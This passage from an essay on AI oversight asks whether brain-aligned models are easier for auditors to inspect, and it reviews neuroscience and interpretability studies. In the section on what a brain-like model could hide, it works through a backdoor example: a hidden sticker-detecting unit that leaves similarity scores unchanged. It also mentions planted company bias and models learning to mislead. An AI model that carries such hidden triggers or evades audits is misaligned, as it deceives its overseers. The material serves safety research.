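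The result had 60 million parameters, and Cowley and colleagues considered it almost impossible to interpret. To shrink it, they first trained a five-layer network to reproduce its predictions for 12 million photographs. They then repeatedly removed filters that contributed little and retrained the network, until its performance had dropped by 5 per cent. They did this separately for each neuron, and the typical compact model had 164 filters, few enough to draw in one diagram.

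The large model was a necessary step. A small network trained directly on the monkey data explained only 11 per cent of the variation in the neurons' responses, because it had too few examples to learn from.

To check that the compact models had captured what the neurons do, the researchers used the models to design new pictures and showed these to the monkeys. Pictures designed to strongly activate a neuron produced about 2.5 times its average response to ordinary photographs. The models also predicted which barely visible changes to a photograph would strengthen or weaken a neuron's response.

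Cowley and colleagues worked out how one compact model responded most to a few small dots. They switched off filters one after another and found that only about ten of the 54 in the third layer mattered much for recognising a dot's size. Of the six most important, four each detected a different part of the dot's curved edge. If the dot is small, the outputs of these four filters overlap and add up to a strong signal. If it is large, their outputs land in different places, and the other two filters, which detect long edges, suppress the response. No single filter in that layer detected dots, so someone inspecting them one by one could have missed what they do together.

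This is a much better explanation than a label such as "dot detector" because it describes how the model gets from the picture to the response. An inspector can use it to predict what will happen if the dot gets larger or a filter stops working.

### Brain fit or small size?

The compact models are both brain-like and readable, but in the larger models the two properties don't go together.

| Model | Median share of variation explained in V4 neurons | Size relative to a compact model |
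|---|---|---|
| Large model | 60% | 5,000 times |
| Compact models | 55% | 1 |
| ResNet50 with linear regression | 45% | 500 times |

The large model matched the neurons best but was the hardest to understand. Compressing it made it understandable and slightly reduced the match. If matching the neurons were what made the compact models understandable, the large model should have been at least as easy to understand.

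The published version, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), reports strong compression for V1 and inferotemporal cortex too. The large model's lead over ordinary classifiers seems smaller than the original estimate of about 50 per cent. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* puts it at more than 30 per cent, which agrees with the medians in the table. The smaller lead doesn't affect the comparison between the large and compact models.

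Other work also suggests that predicting the brain doesn't require a large network. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, networks with two convolutional layers explained 71 per cent of the explainable variation in mouse V1, and networks with four explained 73 per cent. For monkey V1, both explained 56 per cent. In *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues (2025) compressed networks that predict fMRI responses to films. The smaller networks gave more stable interpretations and were better at identifying which film a person had been watching.

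Brain data still helped make the V4 models small, because it gave each model a narrow task. Each compact model predicts one neuron, whereas an image classifier has to distinguish a thousand categories and a language model has to do far more. Neither is likely to keep working if compressed to 164 filters. Researchers could test whether brain-like functions are unusually simple by compressing individual units of an ordinary classifier in the same way. If those units shrank as far and were as easy to follow, similarity to the brain would have contributed nothing to the V4 models' simplicity.

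Auditors could also find that experiment's method useful, since it needs no brain recordings. They could train a small network to imitate one suspicious unit and then analyze the small network. Doing this for every unit would be slow, because a single layer can have hundreds, but some of the work might carry over from one unit to the next. When Cowley and colleagues made all their V4 models share the first three layers, about 50 filters per layer were nearly enough for all the neurons, and the neurons differed mainly in how the later layers combined those filters.

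## What does brain similarity tell us about reading a language model?

Most audits concern language models, but the experiments in which people pointed to features or named them used image models. Language models also predict brain activity, and researchers have begun to identify which of their features do so. Many of these features are easy to name, but they are a small part of what the model represents. They also mostly represent general properties of a text, such as whether it describes a scene or an emotion, while an auditor is usually looking for something more specific.

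### How much of the match is about language?

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that language models predict activity in the human language network, and that transformers predict it better than older designs. The researchers linked the match to the models' skill at predicting the next word, which suggested that the brain might also process language by prediction. They measured neural predictivity using text instead of pictures. Middle layers usually give the best predictions.

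Critics argue that much of this success comes from simple properties of the experiment. Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart tend to look alike whatever the person is hearing. If researchers divide the scans at random between training and testing, nearly every test scan was taken within seconds of a training scan. Feghhi and Hadidi (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a feature that captured only this similarity between neighbouring moments. With scans divided at random, it predicted the recordings better than language models did and accounted for most of the variation the models explained.

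Testing on new passages removes this shortcut. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues found in *From Language to Cognition* (2025) that holding out whole topics for testing halved the raw scores of trained models on one dataset. Even under strict testing, models with random connection strengths scored about half as high as trained ones. These models haven't learned any language, so their scores must come from something simpler. The scores seem to depend mainly on combining information across words. Even averaging the representations of all the words so far gave better predictions than processing only the latest word.

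In one dataset, Feghhi and Hadidi found that sentence length and position in the passage explained everything that untrained models could predict. Those two features plus a list of numbers for each word, the same in every context, accounted for most of what trained models could predict. Word senses and sentence structure added only a little more. In a later *Nature Communications* article, Hadidi, Feghhi and Song report that position and word rate (how many words a person hears per second) fully account for the scores of untrained models and perform about as well as trained ones. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied stricter checks, and none of the language models tested passed.

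Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that many studies avoid these mistakes, and several of the studies below find a match that simple properties can't fully explain. But a raw brain score is even less informative about a language model than about an image model, because any system that takes in words one after another can track their number and position, whatever else it represents.

### Grammar comes early, reasoning later

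AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight Pythia models through training to find out what a model learns as it becomes more brain-like. The models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and each learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers compared 34 saved versions of each model with five sets of brain recordings.

They also gave the models two kinds of language test. Tests of formal competence measure knowledge of linguistic rules, for example whether a model assigns a higher probability to "the keys are" than to "the keys is". Tests of functional competence measure what a model can do with language, such as reason about physical and social situations and recall facts about the world.

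Brain alignment hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens. It then rose sharply until around 8 billion tokens and stayed level for the rest of training. Formal competence also levelled off early, while functional competence kept improving. Across training, brain alignment was significantly more closely related to formal than to functional competence.

Models that were better at next-word prediction also matched the brain better until about 2 billion tokens of training, after which the correlation faded. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that models that surpass people at next-word prediction begin to rely on statistical patterns that people don't use. In the later stages of training, the larger models' brain scores were negatively correlated with how well the models predicted human reading times. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and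 colleagues, 2022) had already found that skill at next-word prediction was a poor guide to brain scores.

A Pythia model has similar brain scores after training on 8 billion tokens and after 300 billion, although the later version has much more knowledge and reasons better. This is discouraging for an auditor, because anything an audit might look for in that added knowledge and reasoning developed after the score had levelled off.

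This is partly because the researchers studied the language network, which responds to sentences but not to arithmetic. People with damage confined to this network can lose their language and still reason, so recordings from it were never likely to show whether a model reasons as people do. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend comparing models with other brain networks, such as those involved in demanding tasks and in thinking about other people's minds.

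Results from other brain areas can be quite different. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compared 630 language and vision models with fMRI recordings and found a correlation of 0.89 between language models' performance and their match with the brain. The people in the scanner were looking at photographs, so the result concerns knowledge about the visual world and doesn't contradict the plateau in the language network.

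### How much can named properties explain?

A language model could match the brain through features that no one can describe. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, tested how much of the match they could account for with named properties. They used SCRIBE, a system in which four language models score each content word in a text on 65 properties, such as colour, motion, number and fear, taking the surrounding words into account. Researchers had previously checked the scores against the judgments of 921 people.

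Seven people listened to autobiographical stories in a scanner. For each voxel, Kolling and Toneva fitted one regression using the activity of LLaMA2-7B, a language model from 2023, one using the SCRIBE scores and one using both. They then squared the correlations between predicted and recorded activity in a new story, and divided up the explained variation as follows:

shared = r²(model) + r²(SCRIBE) − r²(both)

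unique to the model = r²(both) − r²(SCRIBE)

If SCRIBE and the model predict exactly the same variation, all of it is shared, and using both predicts no more than using either alone. If they predict completely different variation, none of it is shared, and using both predicts the sum of what each predicts alone.

| Predictors | Variation explained across the brain |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 3.9% |
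| SCRIBE | 2.8% |
| Both | 3.9% |

The part shared by LLaMA2-7B and SCRIBE was 2.8 percentage points, or 71 per cent of what LLaMA2-7B explained. The other 29 per cent was unique to LLaMA2-7B. Some of that may reflect its longer context, since it had access to at least 256 preceding words and SCRIBE to only ten tokens. SCRIBE explained almost nothing that LLaMA2-7B didn't.

This is encouraging because most of the model's match with the brain overlaps with things people have words for. But the 71 per cent figure applies to the model's predictions of brain activity, not to the model as a whole.

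The regression can build "colour" from small contributions by hundreds of units, so the overlap also doesn't mean that the model has a readable feature for each property.

Some of the shared variation might not concern meaning. Kolling and Toneva added up the SCRIBE scores of all the words heard during each scan, so the totals tend to rise when the speaker talks faster. The model's activity may also contain information about word rate, which the three regressions did not include as a separate variable. A fourth regression that included it could show how much this matters.

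No short list of properties accounts for the overlap. Removing "number", the most important single property, reduced the overlap by about 3 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it by 27 per cent. Concrete properties, such as face, body and music, shared more with the model than abstract ones, such as cognition, benefit and needs. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) also found that concrete linguistic information contributed more to the match than abstract information. An auditor investigating a model's aims would probably care more about abstract information.

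### Which SAE features match the brain?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a more direct test because they produce features that an inspector would read. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained SAEs on two language models and used the features to predict fMRI recordings of eight people listening to stories. GPT-4 sorted the features into categories. The table shows the results for the best layer of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

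| Features used | Correlation with recordings | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic (meaning) | 0.285 | 94% |
| Random set, as many as the semantic features | 0.198 | 65% |
| Syntactic (sentence structure) | 0.127 | 42% |
| Prediction (the model's certainty about the next word) | 0.087 | 29% |
| Lexical (particular words) | 0.019 | 6% |

Semantic features clearly did best, although 94 per cent is less impressive given that a random set reached 65 per cent. The result seems to conflict with the Pythia study, in which brain alignment followed knowledge of linguistic rules, but the two findings could be compatible. That study compared the timing of two improvements, and a model probably learns a lot about word meaning while it learns grammar. Brain alignment and grammatical knowledge could therefore rise together even if meaning is what predicts brain activity.

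Guo and colleagues also had two graduate students check the categories of 500 features per layer. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was highest for syntactic features (0.83), which predicted brain activity much less well than semantic ones. These results therefore don't suggest that people categorise features more easily when the features match the brain better. But sorting features into five broad categories is much easier than predicting what they respond to, so the check provides little evidence about inspectability.

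*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) examines in more detail which features the match depends on. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and an SAE that arranges its roughly 32,000 features from general to specific. For the main groups of voxels they studied, an average of 18 features predicted a voxel's response about as well as all 2,304 units in the layer.

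The regressions relied most on the 128 most general features, which make up 0.4 per cent of the total. Across the whole language network, they selected 828 features, or less than 3 per cent. One of the most common responded to descriptions of places and scenes, and others to emotions, questions or people taking part in events. Two common features reflected only the number of tokens in a sentence, which is higher when the words are rare. In one frontal region, none of the features predicted significantly more than surprisal alone, a measure of how unexpected the words are.

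The scanner may be part of the reason, since responses to specific things may cancel out or disappear when a voxel pools so many neurons. The choice of sentences also matters. A feature that activates only on one politician's name can't help predict responses to 200 sentences that never mention them.

Brain data of this kind are a poor guide to the features that matter most in many audits. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a model to favour one company. The feature for that bias is probably specific and rarely active, so it would be among the thousands of features that the regressions never selected.

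Lepori and colleagues named the features by reading the passages that activated them most strongly, as an auditor would, and some features remained opaque. They then used the names to interpret the brain recordings. They found that one group of voxels, which earlier work couldn't explain, responded to sentences about people, and that similar voxels were concentrated near an area involved in thinking about other minds. This is useful neuroscience, but the recordings did not make any of the features easier to understand.

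### Do brain-matching features matter to the model?

Brain data could still help an auditor if it showed which features a model depends on. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, tested something close to this in three models that process video, sound and text together. They trained SAEs on the models and fitted regressions from the SAE features to fMRI recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. In each model, they then set the roughly 100 features that best matched the brain to zero and measured what changed.

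Removing the brain-matching features worsened predictions of brain activity in all three models, more than removing an equal number of similarly active features did. In one model, Qwen3-Omni, it also lowered accuracy on a test of questions about images and sound from 61.3 to 51.7 per cent, while removing the comparison features lowered it by only about half a point. Across five tests, though, the additional drop averaged just 1.7 points in Qwen3-Omni and was close to zero in the other two models. Matching the brain is therefore an unreliable sign that a feature is important.

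Zhang and colleagues also added seven modules to each model, one for each of seven large networks in the human brain. They trained each module on questions about scenes that had most strongly engaged its network. The routing system chose the module with the matching brain label for only 26 to 30 per cent of questions from episodes it had not seen in training. That is nearly twice the rate expected by chance, but an inspector who relied on the labels to predict which module would handle a question would usually be wrong.

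Zhang and colleagues say their method makes the brain information "readable", meaning that a formula can calculate expected brain responses from the features. This does not require a person to understand what the features represent.

### Comparing explanations with the brain

Kar and colleagues proposed using brain recordings to choose between methods of explaining a model. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) provides some evidence on how well that might work. The paper is about attribution methods, which estimate how much each earlier word contributed to a model's prediction of the next one. For example, if a model predicts "barked" after "the old dog", "dog" should get a high score.

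The researchers moved a ten-word window through each story, so every word received ten scores, one for each position in the window. They used these scores to predict fMRI recordings from 147 people. Two relatively simple methods, both based on how sensitive a model's prediction is to small changes in each word, matched the recordings best. They did better than integrated gradients, which was designed to correct a known weakness of such methods. Nobody has shown that the simpler methods describe the models more accurately, so how well a method matches brain recordings may not reflect its quality.

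The ten scores predicted brain activity better than the model's own internal activity did in areas that process sound, but worse in areas that combine meanings across a sentence. The scores also explained some variation in brain activity that sound and word rate could not.

The final layer's attributions went almost entirely to the most recent word, whatever that word was, so they recorded little more than when words occurred. Yet they matched brain activity better than those of any other layer for a large share of voxels in every region examined. An auditor who chose explanations by their match with the brain could easily choose one that reveals almost nothing about the model. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that such a match is useful evidence only alongside a separate analysis of what the explanation contains.

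Another approach is to derive the directions to inspect from brain recordings. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025) does this with MEG, then trains a small adapter to locate a language model's activity along those directions. Pushing the activity along some of them changed the text the models wrote. The most reliable directions separated common from rare words, and grammatical words such as "of" from words with content. Both are easy to interpret, but an auditor could find them without brain data, using a dictionary and word counts.

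### Training language models on brain data

Since the language network is a poor guide to values and reasoning, researchers have also tried recordings from people making moral judgments. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used fMRI data from people who read short scenarios and rated how wrong the actions were. They trained several older language models to predict these recordings, to answer questions from ETHICS, a set of moral judgments, or to do both. They then tested whether the models had become better at predicting brain activity left out of the training data.

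| Model | Brain score before tuning | After tuning on ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

None of the scores rose significantly, and the standard deviations were around 0.1, far larger than any of the changes. Adding brain data didn't consistently improve the models' moral judgments either. The models predicted activity in areas associated with moral reasoning no better than in visual areas, which the researchers had included as a control. Karpov and colleagues call their attempts unsuccessful and recommend collecting more data.

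Later work suggests that the failure was specific to this experiment. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four people watching several seasons of *Friends*. They kept each model's original connection strengths fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. This improved brain predictions in all nine models tested, which had 4.7 to 104 billion parameters. With simple linear predictions, the correlations rose by 0.032 to 0.066. When they tested the tuned model on a person whose data they had left out, it kept 97 per cent of the improvement.

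Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, found that language models partly match brain activity recorded during deductive reasoning, and that researchers can use these recordings to improve the models. Developers can therefore probably make a language model more like the brain, perhaps even like regions outside the brain's language network.

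Ying and colleagues say that their tuned models "remain interpretable", meaning that one can trace each prediction to video, sound or text. As expected, video mattered most for predicting early visual cortex and sound for auditory cortex. This checks the predictions, but it doesn't test whether people can understand the model's features. Tuning also made the model mix information from the three sources more thoroughly, which might make individual features harder to interpret.

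### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether more brain-aligned language models are easier for people to inspect. People read features in the checks by Guo and colleagues and by Lepori and colleagues, but neither study compared the readability of models with different brain scores.

Suitable models already exist. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes pairs of BERT-based models. One model in each pair was tuned to preserve its match with brain recordings, and the other was tuned to lose it. On recordings of people reading a *Harry Potter* book, the "brain misaligned" model predicted activity in language areas significantly less well than the other for six participants, while the two modelled language about equally well. The researchers used the pairs to study how losing the match affects linguistic ability.

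To test inspectability, researchers could train SAEs with identical settings on both versions and show participants passages that strongly activate a feature. Participants would predict which of several new passages also activates it. The new passages should be similar in length and topic, so that participants can't use those differences to rule out wrong answers. As with image models, the researchers would also need a control version tuned on shuffled recordings.

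Even a clear difference might not carry over to the models that companies now deploy, since BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. The tuning method of Ying and colleagues works on much larger models, so researchers could run the same comparison on them. They would also need to include specific, rarely active features. If they sampled only the general features that predict brain activity, they could find an improvement in features that were already easy to read and miss the ones an auditor most needs to understand.

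## What could a brain-like model still hide from an auditor?

A brain score depends on only a small part of what a model represents. In image networks, researchers can discard all but ten of a layer's dimensions without lowering the network's brain score. The other dimensions could encode almost anything, including behaviour that somebody planted.

### Ten dimensions are enough

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) investigated which parts of a network account for its similarity to the brain. They split each layer's activity into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them, and treated each component as one dimension. This gave about 229,000 dimensions from 48 trained networks. Twenty of the networks were copies of one classifier with different random starting points, 19 were classifiers with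 different designs, and nine shared a design but had learned different tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles.

Chen and Bonner gave each dimension two scores, both based on 872 photographs. For universality, they predicted the dimension from the activity of each of the other networks in its group and took the median correlation. For brain similarity, they predicted it from the fMRI responses of eight people and took the average.

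Most dimensions scored near zero on both universality and similarity to the brain. A small minority scored high on both, and hardly any were shared with the brain but not with other networks. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.61 and 0.68 in the three groups. Part of this relationship arises because activity tends to vary most along universal dimensions, but correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 remained after Chen and Bonner accounted for this.

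They then rebuilt each network's best-matching layer from its ten most universal dimensions and used RSA to compare it with the brain. On average, the scores rose slightly in all three groups, even with only five dimensions. The 20 copies of the same classifier had about 200 dimensions per layer, so ten is roughly 5 per cent of them.

The universal dimensions also seem fairly readable. In a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food. Distances between photographs along these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with distances between their captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

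A LessWrong post titled *Universal dimensions of visual representation* called this some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learning systems arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organised. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to interpret the shared part of a model. But if removing 95 per cent of a layer's dimensions doesn't lower its score, replacing them with others that vary equally little probably wouldn't either, so the score places almost no constraint on those dimensions.

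This is partly because RSA gives more weight to dimensions that vary a lot. Suppose ten dimensions have a standard deviation of 10 and another 190 have a standard deviation of 1. The ten account for 1,000/1,190, or 84 per cent, of the average squared distance between pictures. Chen and Bonner tested the reduced networks only with RSA. Neural predictivity might fall further, because regression can give a large weight to a dimension that varies little. People's brains also share many more than ten dimensions once researchers line up their responses by rotation, so ten dimensions can produce a good RSA score without capturing everything that models and brains have in common.

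### Predicting the model from the brain

Researchers can measure how much of a model a brain-similarity score misses by reversing the usual regression, so that neurons predict the model's units. Muzellec and Kar (2025) did this in *Reverse Predictivity* with image models and recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. Models that explained about half of the variation in the neurons often contained units that the neurons couldn't predict. Prediction between two monkeys' neurons worked about equally well in both directions, so the method doesn't always produce an imbalance.

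Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that recordings from 168 sites in monkeys' brains explained only 12 per cent of the variation in the units of a ResNet-50 trained without category labels. Some of the other 88 per cent may be present in the monkeys' brains but missing from the recordings, since a linear formula can combine 168 sites into at most 168 independent patterns.

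They then trained versions of the network with a penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer dimensions. In the most strongly affected versions, the recordings explained 29 per cent of the variation in the units, up from 12 per cent, but these versions were worse at predicting the neurons. They combined the two directions in a harmonic mean, 2FR/(F + R), where F is the share of variation in the neurons that the model explains and R is the share in the model that the neurons explain. This mean rose from about 20 to 31 per cent, so F must have fallen from about 60 to 33 per cent. A developer who chose by the usual brain score, F, would have picked the version with more activity that the recordings can't explain.

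Reporting both directions would reveal this. It can also make candidate models easier to tell apart, as *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) found.

### A unit that stays silent during the test

Using both directions together can still miss a unit that never responds to the test pictures. For example, the four-picture model could have a third unit that responds only to a small yellow sticker, which none of the four pictures contains.

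| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Dog with sticker (not in the test) | 4 | 0 | 20 |

The third unit adds (0 − 0)² = 0 to the squared distance between any two test pictures. All six distances stay the same, so the correlation with the brain is still 0.94. Neural predictivity doesn't change either, because the third unit's weight always multiplies zero.

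Suppose the next layer labels a picture "vehicle" if units 2 and 3 together exceed unit 1, and "animal" otherwise. It labels all four test pictures correctly, but it labels the dog with the sticker a vehicle. Security researchers call this a backdoor, because someone who planted this unit could control the model's answer with a sticker, and the model would still pass every test on ordinary pictures.

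Testing more pictures helps only if some of them contain the sticker, and even then the rank correlation may hardly change. If one picture in a set of 1,000 has the sticker, it appears in only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2 per cent.

Networks with matching similarity scores can also behave differently even when nobody has planted anything in them. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained 20 ordinary networks to recognise handwritten digits and 20 others with a penalty that pushed units to specialise in particular digits. Both kinds were about 98.5 per cent accurate, and their average RSA similarity to the ordinary networks was nearly identical (0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones). But on heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were right 31.8 per cent of the time and the specialised ones 28.2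 per cent. More specialised units should also be easier to label, so RSA failed to detect a probable difference in readability as well as the difference in behaviour.

Bertram and colleagues also found that a well-chosen 5 per cent of the neurons in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex could score nearly as well as the whole population on RSA and CKA. Scores on these measures can therefore be high without reflecting what most of the neurons do.

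### What the recordings leave out

Researchers could address the sticker example by showing stickers to people in a scanner, but aims and deception are harder to show in photographs. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Chen and Bonner and many others have used, people looked at photographs and indicated whether they had seen each one before. In the language studies, people mostly read sentences or listened to stories. The people in these experiments weren't pursuing hidden goals or misleading anyone, which is the behavior an auditor wants to detect in a model.

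Even a small change in what the brain is doing can weaken its match with a model. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* describes recordings from two monkeys that saw the same 1,320 pictures, once while only looking and once while telling objects apart. The 38 image networks tested predicted the neurons' responses less well during the task, although the researchers had expected better predictions because the networks had learned to recognise objects. A score from passive viewing may therefore overstate how similar a model is to a brain working towards a goal.

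Researchers could scan people who are lying or following secret instructions, but a model might mislead users through a very different process. For example, it might have learned that a certain kind of false answer gets better ratings, without representing the answer as false. A planted behaviour may also have no human counterpart. If a developer trains a model to recommend one company whenever a particular phrase appears, researchers would have no matching brain response to record.

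### Concepts that no person has

Some features might be unreadable because people lack the concept. Colin and colleagues found that DINOv2 and some other general-purpose image models did worse than an ordinary classifier in their tests. They suggest that these models match or exceed human performance partly by developing "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people.

Their experiment only weakly supports this idea, because the more capable models were not reliably less readable. The harder features also tended to be less local, so people may simply have struggled to find a familiar concept in a diffuse heatmap.

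There is better evidence from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many of its internal representations corresponded closely to human chess concepts, although it was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't have.

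They represented a concept as a direction v in one of the network's layers. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with weaker ones. If z⁺ is the layer's activity at some step of the preferred continuation and z⁻ is the activity at the same step of a weaker one, they looked for a direction with

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step.

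This finds something consistently stronger in the lines AlphaZero prefers. Of the directions that met the condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero.

Next, they removed directions that were useless or already familiar to people. To test usefulness, they found an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept, trained it on example positions and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

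Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves, or the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

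The result suggests that people can learn concepts from a machine, so they may be able to learn to understand a feature that nobody has a word for. An auditor's task is harder. Chess has a clear winner, and AlphaZero plays well enough for its moves to serve as correct answers, but an auditor has no known correct answers about a model's aims to check against.

The grandmasters also only had to find moves and did not have to explain the concept behind them. Schut and colleagues described one concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses while improving the placement of one's own pieces, and warned that their explanations might not capture it fully. An auditor could not tell from such a loose description whether a feature was harmful.

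Brain similarity would not have helped find these concepts. If no player had a concept before the study, no recording of a player's brain could have contained a match for it.

### Familiar features with unfamiliar uses

Many of the new chess concepts combined familiar ideas in unusual ways. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that weakens the opponent's king, then gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage. Strong players know about weakened kings and queen sacrifices, but the grandmaster who tried this puzzle missed the plan.

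An auditor can also recognise a feature and still miss how the model uses it. Suppose two loan models each have a feature for the applicant's age. One uses it only to check that the applicant is an adult, while the other also lowers the score of everyone over 60. The same applicants activate the feature in both models, so the auditor would correctly name it "age" in both.

RSA on the layer with this feature would not distinguish the models. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA ignores what later layers do with a representation. Comparing a later layer with brain recordings might reveal the difference, but only if the recordings were of something comparable to a loan decision.

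Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar representations either. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines simple networks without nonlinear functions. Networks that computed exactly the same function could have RSA correlations that varied unpredictably, unless extra constraints forced them to share one geometry.

Switching to another measure may not solve the problem. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes a 2021 study that altered representations in ways known to change what a network computes. Only some similarity measures detected the changes. The paper also cites work by Davari and colleagues, who changed CKA scores to arbitrary values while leaving the network's computation almost the same.

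Yamins and Nayebi are more optimistic because they expect hard tasks to leave networks little freedom. But a planted behaviour is not part of the task the model shares with the brain. In the earlier example, a task required 600 of a layer's 768 units. The theorem doesn't constrain the other 168, and a sticker detector needs only one unit.

### Setting the shared part aside

A supporter of brain alignment could reply that a model doesn't have to match the brain completely. If the shared part is readable, an auditor can label it quickly and spend the remaining time on the part that differs, so a more brain-like model would leave less to investigate.

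Tools for dividing a model in this way already exist. Reverse predictivity identifies which of a model's units can be predicted from brain recordings. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* learns one set of features for several vision models and identifies which features are shared and which belong to a single model.

Evidence also suggests that people can interpret the shared part. In Hebart's comparison of 162 vision models, people looked at the pictures with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether they had a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither in common. Among the most widely shared dimensions, people answered "neither" for only 4 per cent. Training models to agree with human similarity judgments made their dimensions more widely shared in eight of nine cases, so developers may be able to make more of a model interpretable.

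The part left over is mostly unreadable. People answered "neither" for 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions. On average, these dimensions also contributed as much to a model's geometry as the widely shared ones. Setting the shared part aside would therefore spare the auditor only the easier work. Some of the unreadable dimensions may be mixtures of ordinary features, because the study's method can't recover features in superposition. If so, an SAE might make them readable.

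The auditor would also need to divide a layer's activity fairly completely into shared and unshared dimensions, but SAEs miss part of that activity, so the auditor can't sort all of it. There is no obvious cutoff between the two groups, because many dimensions in both studies are only partly shared. The highest score in Hebart's study was 0.54, on a scale where 1 would mean that a dimension recurs perfectly in every model.

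The auditor would then have to find inputs that activate the remainder. The sticker detector doesn't activate on ordinary pictures, so it wouldn't appear among the shared or unshared features. An auditor could search for unusual inputs or study the connection strengths directly, but brain recordings don't help with either.

The auditor also couldn't safely ignore the shared features. The auditor would still have to trace how the age feature, which would count as shared, affects loan decisions. Widely shared features can also be faulty. Chen and Bonner point out that if researchers trained a set of networks to count red pixels, that useless feature would count as universal within the set. Similarly, if every chest X-ray model in a comparison had learned from films with a hospital's stamp in the corner, the stamp detector would look like a normal shared feature. Comparing the models with brains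 might not expose it, because a radiologist's visual cortex responds to printed letters whether or not they matter to the diagnosis.

Even where the division is useful, an auditor may not need brain data to make it. The dimensions that match the brain are largely the ones that recur across networks, so an auditor could find many of them by comparing the model with other public models. An auditor looking for a planted behaviour would probably do best to compare the model with an earlier version of itself, from before anyone could have planted the behaviour.

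## Is brain alignment a workable strategy for oversight?

Developers don't yet have a good reason to use brain alignment to oversee AI systems. Brain recordings are scarce, training on them can make a model less accurate, and a developer can raise a model's brain score without making any of its features easier to read. Auditors also have tools that work on any model. Those tools are unreliable, so a better method would be welcome, but training directly for readable features and applying neuroscientists' methods to ordinary models both look more promising than brain alignment.

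### What supporters propose

The broadest case for using neuroscience in AI safety is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues. It sorts safety work into three kinds, following a 2018 DeepMind scheme. Robustness means coping safely with unexpected inputs. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, not just what they literally asked for. Assurance, or oversight, means checking that a system works as intended, and it includes interpretability. The roadmap evaluates eight proposals.

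| Proposal | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Work out how the brain's senses stay robust, and copy this | Robustness |
| Simulate a brain and body from recorded activity and behaviour | Simulation |
| Simulate a brain from its cells and wiring | Simulation |
| Build better models of human thinking | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness |
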